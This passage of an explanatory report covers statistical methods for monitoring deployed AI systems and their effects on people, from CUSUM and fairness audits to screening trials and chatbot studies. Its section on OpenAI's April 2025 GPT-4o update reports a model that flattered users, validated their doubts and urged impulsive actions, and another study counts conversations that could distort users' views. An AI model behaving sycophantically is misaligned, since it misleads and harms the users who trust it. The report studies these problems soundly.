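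One compromise is to keep a short record of every case and the full text of a random sample. Suppose the office's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year and the office keeps the text of 1%. That is enough to estimate how often common errors occur, but if only 20 conversations contain a dangerous mistake, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none of them. The office should therefore also keep conversations that lead to a complaint or that its software flags as dangerous. It should not add these to the random sample when it calculates error rates, because they are not typical.

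### How long it takes to see a difference

Suppose an employer's software selects 10% of applicants from one group and 8% from another. The selection-rate ratio is 0.8, right at the limit of the four-fifths rule. To detect this difference with a test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it), the employer needs this many applicants in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

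With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, this is 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 applicants per group. If 50 people from each group apply each week, the employer will have to wait 64 weeks. By then, it will have selected about 64 fewer people from the second group than it would have at the first group's rate. If the second group's rate were 5%, about 430 applicants per group would be enough, which would take nine weeks.

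If the employer tested every week to find out sooner, it would get more false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. Over 52 independent weekly windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the average is 2.6 a year. An office that tested ten outcomes this way would investigate an average of 26 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

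Testing many inputs also causes false alarms. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor compared 22 input features with their original distributions at every step. It gave occasional alerts before anything had changed, and the alerts did not track the size of the real drift.

The employer could demand stronger evidence each week, for example by testing at the 0.1% level. This would cut the chance of a false alarm over the year to about 5%, but each test would use only that week's 100 applicants and would almost never detect a difference of two points. A better method has to combine evidence across weeks.

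### Adding up small changes

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that keeps a running total of bad results:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is how far the result in week t is above the baseline, k is a small allowance for normal variation, and S_t is the running total after week t. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later problem. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, h.

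The benefit office's baseline for late payments is 8%, and anything above 10% counts as failure. The office could set k at 1 percentage point, half the rise it wants to detect, and h at 4 points.

| Week | Share paid late | x (points above 8%) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.4% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.9% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
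| 6 | 11.3% | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The total passes 4 in week 6, so the alarm goes off. With about 450 correct claims a week, this rule would give a false alarm roughly once a decade. A simpler rule, applied to each week separately with an alarm above 11.8%, has a similar rate of false alarms but would not have gone off in any of the six weeks. If the true share rose to 10% and stayed there, CUSUM would take about five weeks on average to go off, and the simpler rule about eleven. A lower h would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

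Narla applied CUSUM to the gap between groups' selection rates, with a tolerated gap of 0.10, an allowance of 0.01, and an alarm when the running total exceeded 0.10. A gap that settled at 0.15 would add 0.04 to the total at each check and trigger the alarm at the third. The monitor distinguished models that had never met the standard from those that met it and later got worse. However, Narla simulated the decline, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but not how often real systems drift.

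### Tests that stay valid at every look

CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, however high the limit. That is acceptable for a weekly check, but an office that wants to accuse its provider of discrimination needs stronger evidence. Repeating an ordinary test until it gives the desired answer doesn't provide that evidence. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps looking is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

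Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem by treating the test as a series of imaginary bets against the claim that a system is fair:

1. The auditor starts with £1.
2. Before seeing the next two decisions, one from each group, she chooses a stake, λ, based on earlier results. A positive stake is a bet that the system will select the person from the first group more often.
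3. She multiplies her money by 1 + λ × (y₁ − y₂), where y is 1 if the system selected the person and 0 if it did not.
4. If she ever has £20, she concludes that the system is unfair.

If the system selects both groups at the same rate, her bets make no profit on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often she looks and whenever she stops.

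Suppose she starts with £1 and always bets 20% of her money that the benefit office's model checks more disabled claimants than others. Her money stays the same when the model treats both claimants in a pair alike. If the model picks only the disabled claimant in 30 pairs and only the other claimant in 10, she has 1.2³⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about £25, and can stop.

Large differences can be detected quickly. If the rates were 20% and 8%, an auditor who chose the best stake from the start would need about 100 pairs on average, or two weeks at 50 pairs a week. If they were 10% and 8%, she would need about 2,450 pairs, or 49 weeks, and longer in practice because she has to learn the best stake. The method lets her stop early when the evidence is strong, but she still needs enough cases to provide that evidence.

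Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on data about credit, income and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms, and correcting for the repetition made the test slower than the betting method to detect a gap. They also extended the method to handle samples that over-represent some people, by weighting the results, and to allow for a tolerated gap. The benefit office would need that allowance because its baseline is not exact equality. But the method may never detect a gap that opens and soon closes.

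The office could use CUSUM for weekly monitoring, since it reacts to recent changes, and the betting test when it needs evidence for a formal finding.

When a provider updates a model, a fairness result for the old version may not apply to the new one. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study how many cases an auditor needs if the owner may replace the model. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the class of models the owner might switch to. She estimates the gap in selection rates and identifies replacements that would leave that gap unchanged. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many cases. With 1,000 cases, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 percentage points on reoffending data and 0.8 on data about pupils.

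This approach could help an office approve planned updates in advance. It does not help when a provider switches to a model outside the agreed class. Ajarra and Basu also do not cover tests that check the data more than once, which they leave to future work.

Once an alarm goes off, staff usually want to choose cases that might reveal the cause, such as claims from people with several jobs. Ordinary statistics don't allow them to choose each case based on the last, but the method Zhou and colleagues propose does, and it sometimes reaches a firm conclusion after only 20 cases. It looks for any sizeable group for which the system performs below a set standard. Finding no such group is reassuring only if the search was good enough to find one.

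### Late, missing and selective labels

All these methods require the office to know what happened in each case. Researchers call the recorded answer or outcome a label. Labels often arrive late or not at all, or exist only for cases that somebody chose to examine.

Late labels add to the time it takes to notice a problem. The office counts a payment as late after 21 days, so CUSUM takes eight weeks to detect a problem instead of five. Data on rent arrears takes even longer to arrive. If checks start pushing people into debt on 1 January, the office will not have the full results for that quarter until the end of May. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* compared several delays in a simulated mental health service. With immediate labels, the monitor gave an alarm soon after performance began to fall, but with realistic delays of months or years, it gave no alarm before the simulation ended.

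The labels that arrive first can also be misleading. Easy appeals finish sooner than difficult ones, so the most recent month's appeals always look quick. The office should compare cases at the same age, for example by measuring the share of each month's appeals that got an answer within 30 days.

While the office waits for labels, it can watch for early signs such as a rise in unusual incomes or in calls about missing payments, though these can miss concept drift. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes existing tests that allow for late labels or use a second model to estimate errors.

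When labels are missing, an organisation can sometimes create substitutes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the output of an AI tool that analyses scans. Staff then examine the disagreements. But the language model can extract the wrong diagnosis, and if the radiologist saw the AI tool's output before writing the report, the report may repeat the tool's mistake, which the comparison would then miss.

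Selective labels are the hardest to notice. Suppose the benefit office's caseworkers check the 600 highest-scoring claims in a quarter and find 72 overpayments. This matches the baseline, but the caseworkers learn nothing about the 5,400 claims they did not check.

The office can estimate how many overpayments the model missed by checking 120 of those claims at random. If 6 contain an overpayment, the estimated rate is 5%, which suggests that the model missed 270 overpayments and found only 21% of the total. The 95% interval for the rate is 2.3% to 10.5%, so the number missed could be from about 125 to 570. Random checks in later quarters, made after payment as in a silent run, would narrow this range.

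Feedback from users is selective too. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The share of bad ratings is therefore a poor estimate of how many people had a bad experience, though a rise in bad ratings can still be an early warning of a problem.

### Correcting a machine judge

Many chatbot conversations have no later outcome that shows whether the advice was right. Reading 100,000 conversations would take years of staff time, so deployers often use a second language model as a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations typically report the judge's figure without a confidence interval, even though the judge also makes mistakes.

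Suppose the judge flags 4% of the 100,000 conversations as containing wrong advice. Staff then read a random 1,000 of them without seeing the judge's answers.

| | Staff find wrong advice | Staff find no wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 35 | 5 |
| Judge does not flag it | 15 | 945 |

Staff found wrong advice in 5% of the sample, and the judge flagged it in 4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction called prediction-powered inference, which adds this one-percentage-point difference to the judge's rate for all the conversations. That rate is also 4%, so the corrected estimate is 5%.

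The interval depends on how often the judge and staff disagree, as well as on the difference between their rates. The variance of the estimate is:

j(1 − j) ÷ N + (d − b²) ÷ n

Here j is the judge's rate (0.04), N is the number of conversations it judged (100,000), d is the share of the sample on which it disagreed with staff (0.02), b is the correction (0.01), and n is the size of the sample (1,000). The result is 0.0000203. Its square root is 0.0045, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 4.1% to 5.9%. The judge's rate alone would give an interval of 3.9% to 4.1%, which looks much more precise but excludes the corrected estimate of 5%.

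Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 conversations that staff read, so having the judge read another million would barely help. A poor judge may not help at all. If it disagreed with staff on 5% of the sample, the margin would be 1.4 points, about the same as with the staff's 1,000 answers alone. Chen and colleagues also describe a version of the method that gives less weight to a poor judge.

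The office must repeat the human check when the chatbot changes. Suppose a new version makes subtler mistakes, and the judge now catches 35% of them instead of 70%. If 5% of conversations still contain wrong advice, the judge's rate will fall to about 2.25%. Adding the old correction gives 3.25%, so the office will wrongly conclude that its chatbot has improved.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. It measures a judge's quality as the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, reusing one model's correction for the other led to a confident finding that the better model was worse.

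New methods can reduce how much people have to read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines machine judges with human checks to produce estimates that remain valid however often the results are checked. Its method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of news headlines containing misinformation to within an interval ten points wide, compared with 742 for the next best method.

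### When a prediction changes the outcome

A correct label can still mislead if the system has changed the outcome, an effect called performativity. Suppose a hospital alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would get worse without extra treatment. Doctors respond by treating all 100, and the treatment prevents 15 of the 30 from getting worse. The alert's measured precision is then 15%, when it would have been 30% without the treatment.

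*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model's measured accuracy can drop when its alerts lead to care that prevents the decline it predicted. A hospital that sees the drop might retrain the model to give these patients lower scores, or switch the alert off. Without the alert, 15 more patients in every 100 would get worse.

A model's predictions can also appear accurate because doctors acted on them. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die whatever doctors do, although 60 of them would survive with treatment. If doctors believe the model and withhold treatment, and 90 patients die, the prediction will appear to be right 90% of the time. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after launch while its use harms patients, and that a decline in its ability to separate high-risk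 from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit. A CUSUM alarm on accuracy can't distinguish harm from benefit.

The benefit office's model is less exposed to this problem, because checking a claim shows whether it was already wrong and does not change whether it was. If the office used a model to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent and offered them help, that model would be more like the hospital alert.

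The first remedy is to log what staff did after each prediction and to monitor how many patients get worse overall, which is the outcome the hospital cares about. This avoids mistaking a successful alert for a failing one. But the overall figure also changes with the season and the kinds of patients who arrive, so it can't show how much the alert contributed. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that monitoring in this situation requires answering a causal question, such as what would have happened to these patients without the alert.

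One way to estimate this is to look only at patients who received standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this can work without withholding treatment from anyone if doctors' choices about whom to treat meet certain conditions, but they often may not. Suppose doctors give extra treatment to the 50 flagged patients who look sickest, including 25 of the 30 who would otherwise get worse. Only 5 of the other 50 get worse, so the alert appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 30%.

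A more reliable method is to hide the alert for some patients chosen at random and compare the groups. If 30% of flagged patients get worse without the alert and 15% with it, as in the example, the hospital would need about 120 flagged patients in each group. In the group without the alert, 36 patients would get worse instead of 18, so the test would harm 18 people. If the hospital flags 100 patients a month, wrongly switching off the alert would harm about 15 people every month, but the chance to prevent that does not give the hospital permission to harm the 18 in the test.

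*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes randomised trials as ideal but notes that cost, time or doubts about equipoise can rule them out. Equipoise means that experts don't know which option is better for patients. It is most likely at launch, so that is the best time for a trial. An ethics committee should approve the trial, and doctors should remain free to treat anyone they think is ill. A statistical test that stays valid however often the results are checked would let the hospital stop the trial as soon as the benefit is clear.

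Once a trial has shown that the alert saves people, it is much harder to justify hiding it again just to keep the monitoring accurate. If the hospital can't introduce the alert everywhere at once, it can choose the order of the wards at random and compare those that have it with those still waiting. It could also compare patients just above the cut-off with those just below, who are similar but don't trigger an alert. Comparing patients near the cut-off doesn't withhold the alert from anyone for the sake of the study, but it needs many patients and gives no information about those with the highest scores.

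## Measuring effects on people and institutions

A system can stay accurate without benefiting the people it is meant to help. An output helps someone only if it changes a decision, the decision leads to action, and the action improves the person's life. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical model that schools use to identify pupils who may drop out.

| Link | How it can break | What the school should record |
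|---|---|---|
| From output to decision | Teachers never open the scores, or already know who is struggling | Who saw each score, and whether it changed their plans |
| From decision to action | No tutor is free | The help each pupil was offered and received |
| From action to outcome | The tutoring doesn't work, or the warning discourages the pupil | Graduation, compared with similar pupils who got no warning |
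| From outcome to later outputs | Tutored pupils graduate, so the retrained model treats pupils like them as safe | Which pupils in the training data had help |

The model's effect on graduation can change even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose it correctly flags 1,000 pupils. Teachers open the scores of 670 of them and find tutors for 400, and tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. That produces 40 more graduates. If half of the 400 would have had a tutor anyway, the model adds only 20, and if the school has no tutors, it adds none.

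### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin ran a system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, race and family income, to predict whether they would finish high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. The state recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to high-risk pupils first.

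*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

These figures can't show whether the labels helped, because high-risk pupils were already less likely to graduate. The researchers compared pupils with almost identical scores on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. If the high-risk label brought useful help, the pupils just on the high-risk side should graduate at a higher rate than those just on the moderate-risk side.

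The estimated jump was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, it was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. A five-point gain would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rate between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no gain. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included in the estimate, and the researchers would have needed nearly four times as many for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect.

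Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

About two thirds of Wisconsin's school districts logged on at least once a year, so many staff could see the scores. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on the help that pupils received. The state therefore can't tell whether pupils got too little help or help that didn't work.

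The system may also have done harm. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had a predicted chance of about 35% and non-white pupils about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white pupils first. Some former pupils objected to the labels. The Markup's *Takeaways From Our Investigation Into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, as saying of such pupils that "you're already labeling them". Perdomo and colleagues did not measure whether labels discouraged anyone.

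The researchers also tested a simpler model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual data. The researchers argue that help that raised the graduation rate by five percentage points would do equally well in either group, because both have plenty of room to improve. This assumes that the same help works as well for both groups, which nobody has tested, and school-level targeting would miss struggling pupils in good schools. But it would need much less personal data and would direct attention to remedies, such as smaller classes, that individual scores cannot identify.

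### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much stronger because it includes a large randomised trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

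The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. These cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
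|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ecancer still presents the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved. The trial was designed to check that AI did not make screening much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that. They acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Confirming a true reduction of 12% would take about 570,000 women in each group.

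The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of a benefit to women's health than it seems. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. The other 65 cancers could be dangerous ones that AI caught more than two years early, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. If AI mostly caught cancers early, later rounds of screening should find fewer in the AI group. The trial's lead researcher, Kristina Lång, has called for studies of those rounds.

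A health service short of radiologists still has a good reason to use the software. In the interim results, it cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and the final results make a large rise in interval cancers unlikely. The benefit to the institution is therefore better established than the benefit to patients. The trial used one AI system and one type of scanner, with fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital that differs in any of these should check its own results.

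### The chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

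The new version did well in most of OpenAI's offline tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given different versions, and the people who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well.

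The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

An A/B test is normally a randomised trial, so the design was strong, but the outcome it measured was badly chosen. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and regret it a month later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

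OpenAI has not published figures on how many people acted on the model's encouragement, so the case shows that a model can have good metrics and still behave harmfully, but not how much harm followed. OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as sycophancy block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Designs that can show an effect

The effect of a system is the difference between what happened to people and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every study design estimates it from a comparison group.

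| Design | Comparison | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People or sites assigned by chance to have the system or not | Control over who gets it, and real doubt about which is better | Can be slow and expensive |
| Staggered introduction | Sites that already have the system against those still waiting, in random order | Several sites and the same measurements at each | Ends once every site has the system |
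| Comparison around a cut-off | People just above a score threshold against those just below | A strict threshold and many people near it | Gives no information about people far from the threshold |
| Before-and-after with controls | The change at one site against the change at a similar site without the system | Records from both sites for months before launch | Assumes that both sites would otherwise have changed alike |

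Suppose the benefit office suspects that needless checks push people behind on their rent. Among claimants with correct claims, 12% of those it checks are behind 60 days later, and it thinks the figure would be 9% without a check. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, it would need about 1,630 claimants in each group. If it used half of its 200 monthly checks on randomly chosen claims from the middle of the ranking, it would have enough checked claimants in about 16 months.

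Comparing claims just above the cut-off with those just below it would not change who gets checked, but it would take much longer. With 20 claims from each side every month, the office would need almost seven years. This design suits national systems that make many thousands of decisions. Even Wisconsin did not have enough pupils near the cut-off.

When a system changes how a whole school or office works, the organisation has to randomise sites instead of people. This makes the trial less informative, because people at the same site tend to have similar outcomes. To find how many independent people the sample is worth, divide its size by:

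1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people per site, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sites. The US trial had about 38,000 pupils in 73 schools, or about 520 per school. If ρ were 0.05, the divisor would be 27, and the trial would be about as precise as one with 1,400 independent pupils. Adding schools would improve precision much more than adding pupils at the same schools.

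A before-and-after comparison with controls is often the cheapest option, because the records may already exist. Suppose late payments rise from 8% to 11% after a county office launches a system, while those in a neighbouring county without the system rise from 9% to 11%. The estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. Without the comparison, the office would have attributed all three points to the system. But if the neighbouring county hired more staff that year, the comparison is misleading. The office should check that late payments followed similar trends in both counties before launch, and look for anything else that changed in either county.

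A small deployer can usually afford this design, and a staggered introduction costs little more for an organisation that has to launch site by site anyway. A new randomised trial makes sense when a system will affect many people or could do serious harm, and when nobody has already run a relevant trial.

### Feedback loops

A system's effects can return to it as data. In policing, officers find more crime where they patrol more, and software that learns from their records may send them back to the same places. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a simple model of this loop:

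1. Each day, the software sends one officer to area A or area B, with odds that match each area's share of recorded crimes.
2. If the officer sees a crime, it goes into the records.
3. The new records set the odds for the next day.

Suppose a visit reveals a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11 ÷ 21 of them, or 52.4%. Even if the records start at exactly that share, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is:

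(0.524 × 0.11) ÷ (0.524 × 0.11 + 0.476 × 0.10) = 54.8%

Patrols record more crime in B both because more crime happens there and because more patrols are there to see it. This happens again each time the patrols are divided, so in the long run they all go to B.

This divergence can be very slow, however. If the two areas started with equal records, area A's records would typically have to grow about 58-fold before B's share reached 60%. The records could diverge much faster under software that sends officers only to the areas with the highest predictions, as the commercial product PredPol does.

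Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because people report them whether or not an officer is there. Area A's long-run share of patrols becomes:

(1 + κ) ÷ 2 − √(((1 + κ) ÷ 2)² − sκ)

Here s is A's true share of crime, and κ is the ratio of the sum of the two crime rates to their difference, multiplied by the ratio of the weight given to residents' reports to the weight given to officers' discoveries. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, so that B has 67% of the crime. If both sources have equal weight, κ is 3 and B gets 73% of the patrols. If reports have a tenth of the total weight, κ is one third and B gets 91%.

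This model favours the police by assuming that officers and residents record crime at the true rate everywhere, and it leaves out much of what happens in a real city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses simulations of Baltimore and finds predictive policing fairer and more accurate than an older method based on crime hotspots. But predictive policing amplified bias faster in most scenarios. The method that spread patrols most evenly in a short simulation could also fail to do so in a longer one, so a short pilot could favour the wrong system.

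A police department should record every patrol, including those that find nothing, so that it can compare crimes per patrol instead of total crimes. The benefit office faces a similar feedback loop if its provider retrains the model only on claims the model chose for checking. Checking some claims at random provides data that don't depend on the model's earlier choices.

Fairness rules can have delayed effects too. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated lending with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

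75p − 150(1 − p)

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates how loans affect borrowers' credit scores. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15. Borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even at 80%, so without a fairness rule it lends mostly to people who are likely to benefit. When the simulated bank had to lend to Black and white applicants at equal rates, it made so many risky loans to Black applicants that their average score fell.

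When a default cost the bank ten times its profit from a repaid loan, the bank was more cautious, and the same rule did not lower the average. A rule that equalised lending rates among people who would repay did not lower it at either cost. Whether a rule lowers the average therefore depends on the bank's costs as well as the rule. The simulation assumes that a refusal does an applicant no harm, so it may understate the harm of lending less. A real lender should replace the assumed gains and losses with records of what happened to earlier borrowers, as the method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) does.

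### What chatbots do to their users

Chatbots can affect people's moods, relationships and beliefs. These effects don't appear in any record of decisions, but companies have vast numbers of conversations to study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for signs that a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, replace their own moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

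The most common severe problem, a potential to distort reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got more thumbs-up ratings than average. That fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o and is a good reason not to measure benefit by ratings. But the study, two of whose authors work at Anthropic, mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

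Averages can also hide the people most at risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The software used to classify conversations could make mistakes, and people chose whether to answer the survey.

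*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the same group. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and assigned each to one of nine combinations of text or voice and type of conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

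People who used the chatbot for longer ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels of both. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. Voice users were less lonely than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That result is also hard to interpret, because voice users talked for longer, averaging 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the voice's style, compared with 4.4 for text users. If voice causes people to talk for longer, the adjustment removes part of voice's effect on loneliness.

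*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows why a control group matters. In this trial with students, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, perhaps because the students were making friends, but it fell faster in the group with the AI tool. Without the control group, evaluators would have attributed the whole fall to the tool. The benefits were small. The standardised effect on calmness was 0.04, and the combined score for positive mood did not change.

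Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, may have different effects. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so at the second survey, when heavier use was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being. The link from early use to later well-being was weak, at about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

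The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone may turn to a chatbot after losing touch with friends. The 63% who did not return may also have fared differently from those who did.

The findings on heavy use are consistent enough across these studies to justify a closer look, though they don't establish that chatbots harm most users. A company that runs a chatbot should report results for its heaviest users separately, and offer a randomly chosen group of them a change, such as reminders to take a break. Comparing that group's well-being with that of the other heavy users several months later would test whether the chatbot's design affects well-being, which surveys of existing habits can't do.

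### What to ask of small and large deployers

Social effects can appear too slowly to guide decisions, but deployers can measure the steps that lead to them sooner. A Wisconsin pupil flagged in eighth grade would not graduate for at least four years, and the state retrained its models every year. However, a school can find out within a term whether flagged pupils got a tutor, and if they didn't, it need not wait for graduation figures to know that the system isn't working. Amsterdam learned within a few months that its welfare model selected cases no better than staff did.

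Another objection is that deployers control only part of what happens. The benefit office can't prevent rent rises or factory closures, for example. A good comparison group solves much of this problem, because such events affect both groups. The office is then answerable for the difference its checks make to rent arrears, not for the county's total. Effects that spread beyond the people in the study, such as landlords refusing tenants on benefits, are harder to attribute. No single office can measure them well, so a regulator or national agency should.

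Not every deployer needs to run its own trial. Cost is the best objection to requiring one, because a trial can cost a small organisation more than the software. A clinic that uses the same AI system as the Swedish trial, with similar scanners and staff, can rely largely on that evidence and monitor whether its radiologists follow the same procedure. Technical metrics are enough for routine monitoring when someone has already tested the rest of the chain in similar conditions. Deployers of most hiring and benefits software should not assume that anyone has done this testing.

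| | Small deployer, such as a clinic or a charity | Large deployer, such as a national agency or a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Look for trials of similar systems and write down how the output should lead to a benefit | Plan a randomised trial or a staggered introduction |
| During use | Record what staff did with each output, and telephone 30 affected people twice a year | Follow outcomes against a comparison group, with separate results for those most at risk |
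| In later years | Share anonymous counts with similar organisations | Pay for long-term follow-up and publish the results even if there is no effect |
| If the effect remains unclear | Tell readers that the benefit is unproven | Extend the study and test a simpler alternative |

Thirty telephone calls can reveal problems that nobody had thought to count. If a problem affects one person in ten, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 people called will have experienced it. Thirty calls are too few to measure a small effect, however.

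Small deployers can also pool their data. If 20 counties of the same size combined their records, the comparison around the cut-off would take about four months instead of almost seven years. The provider is often best placed to organise this because it already supplies all the counties, but it has an interest in a favourable result. The counties should therefore agree in advance which outcome to measure and which method to use, and ask a university or regulator to do the analysis.

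## Incidents, complaints, and the decision to change or withdraw a system

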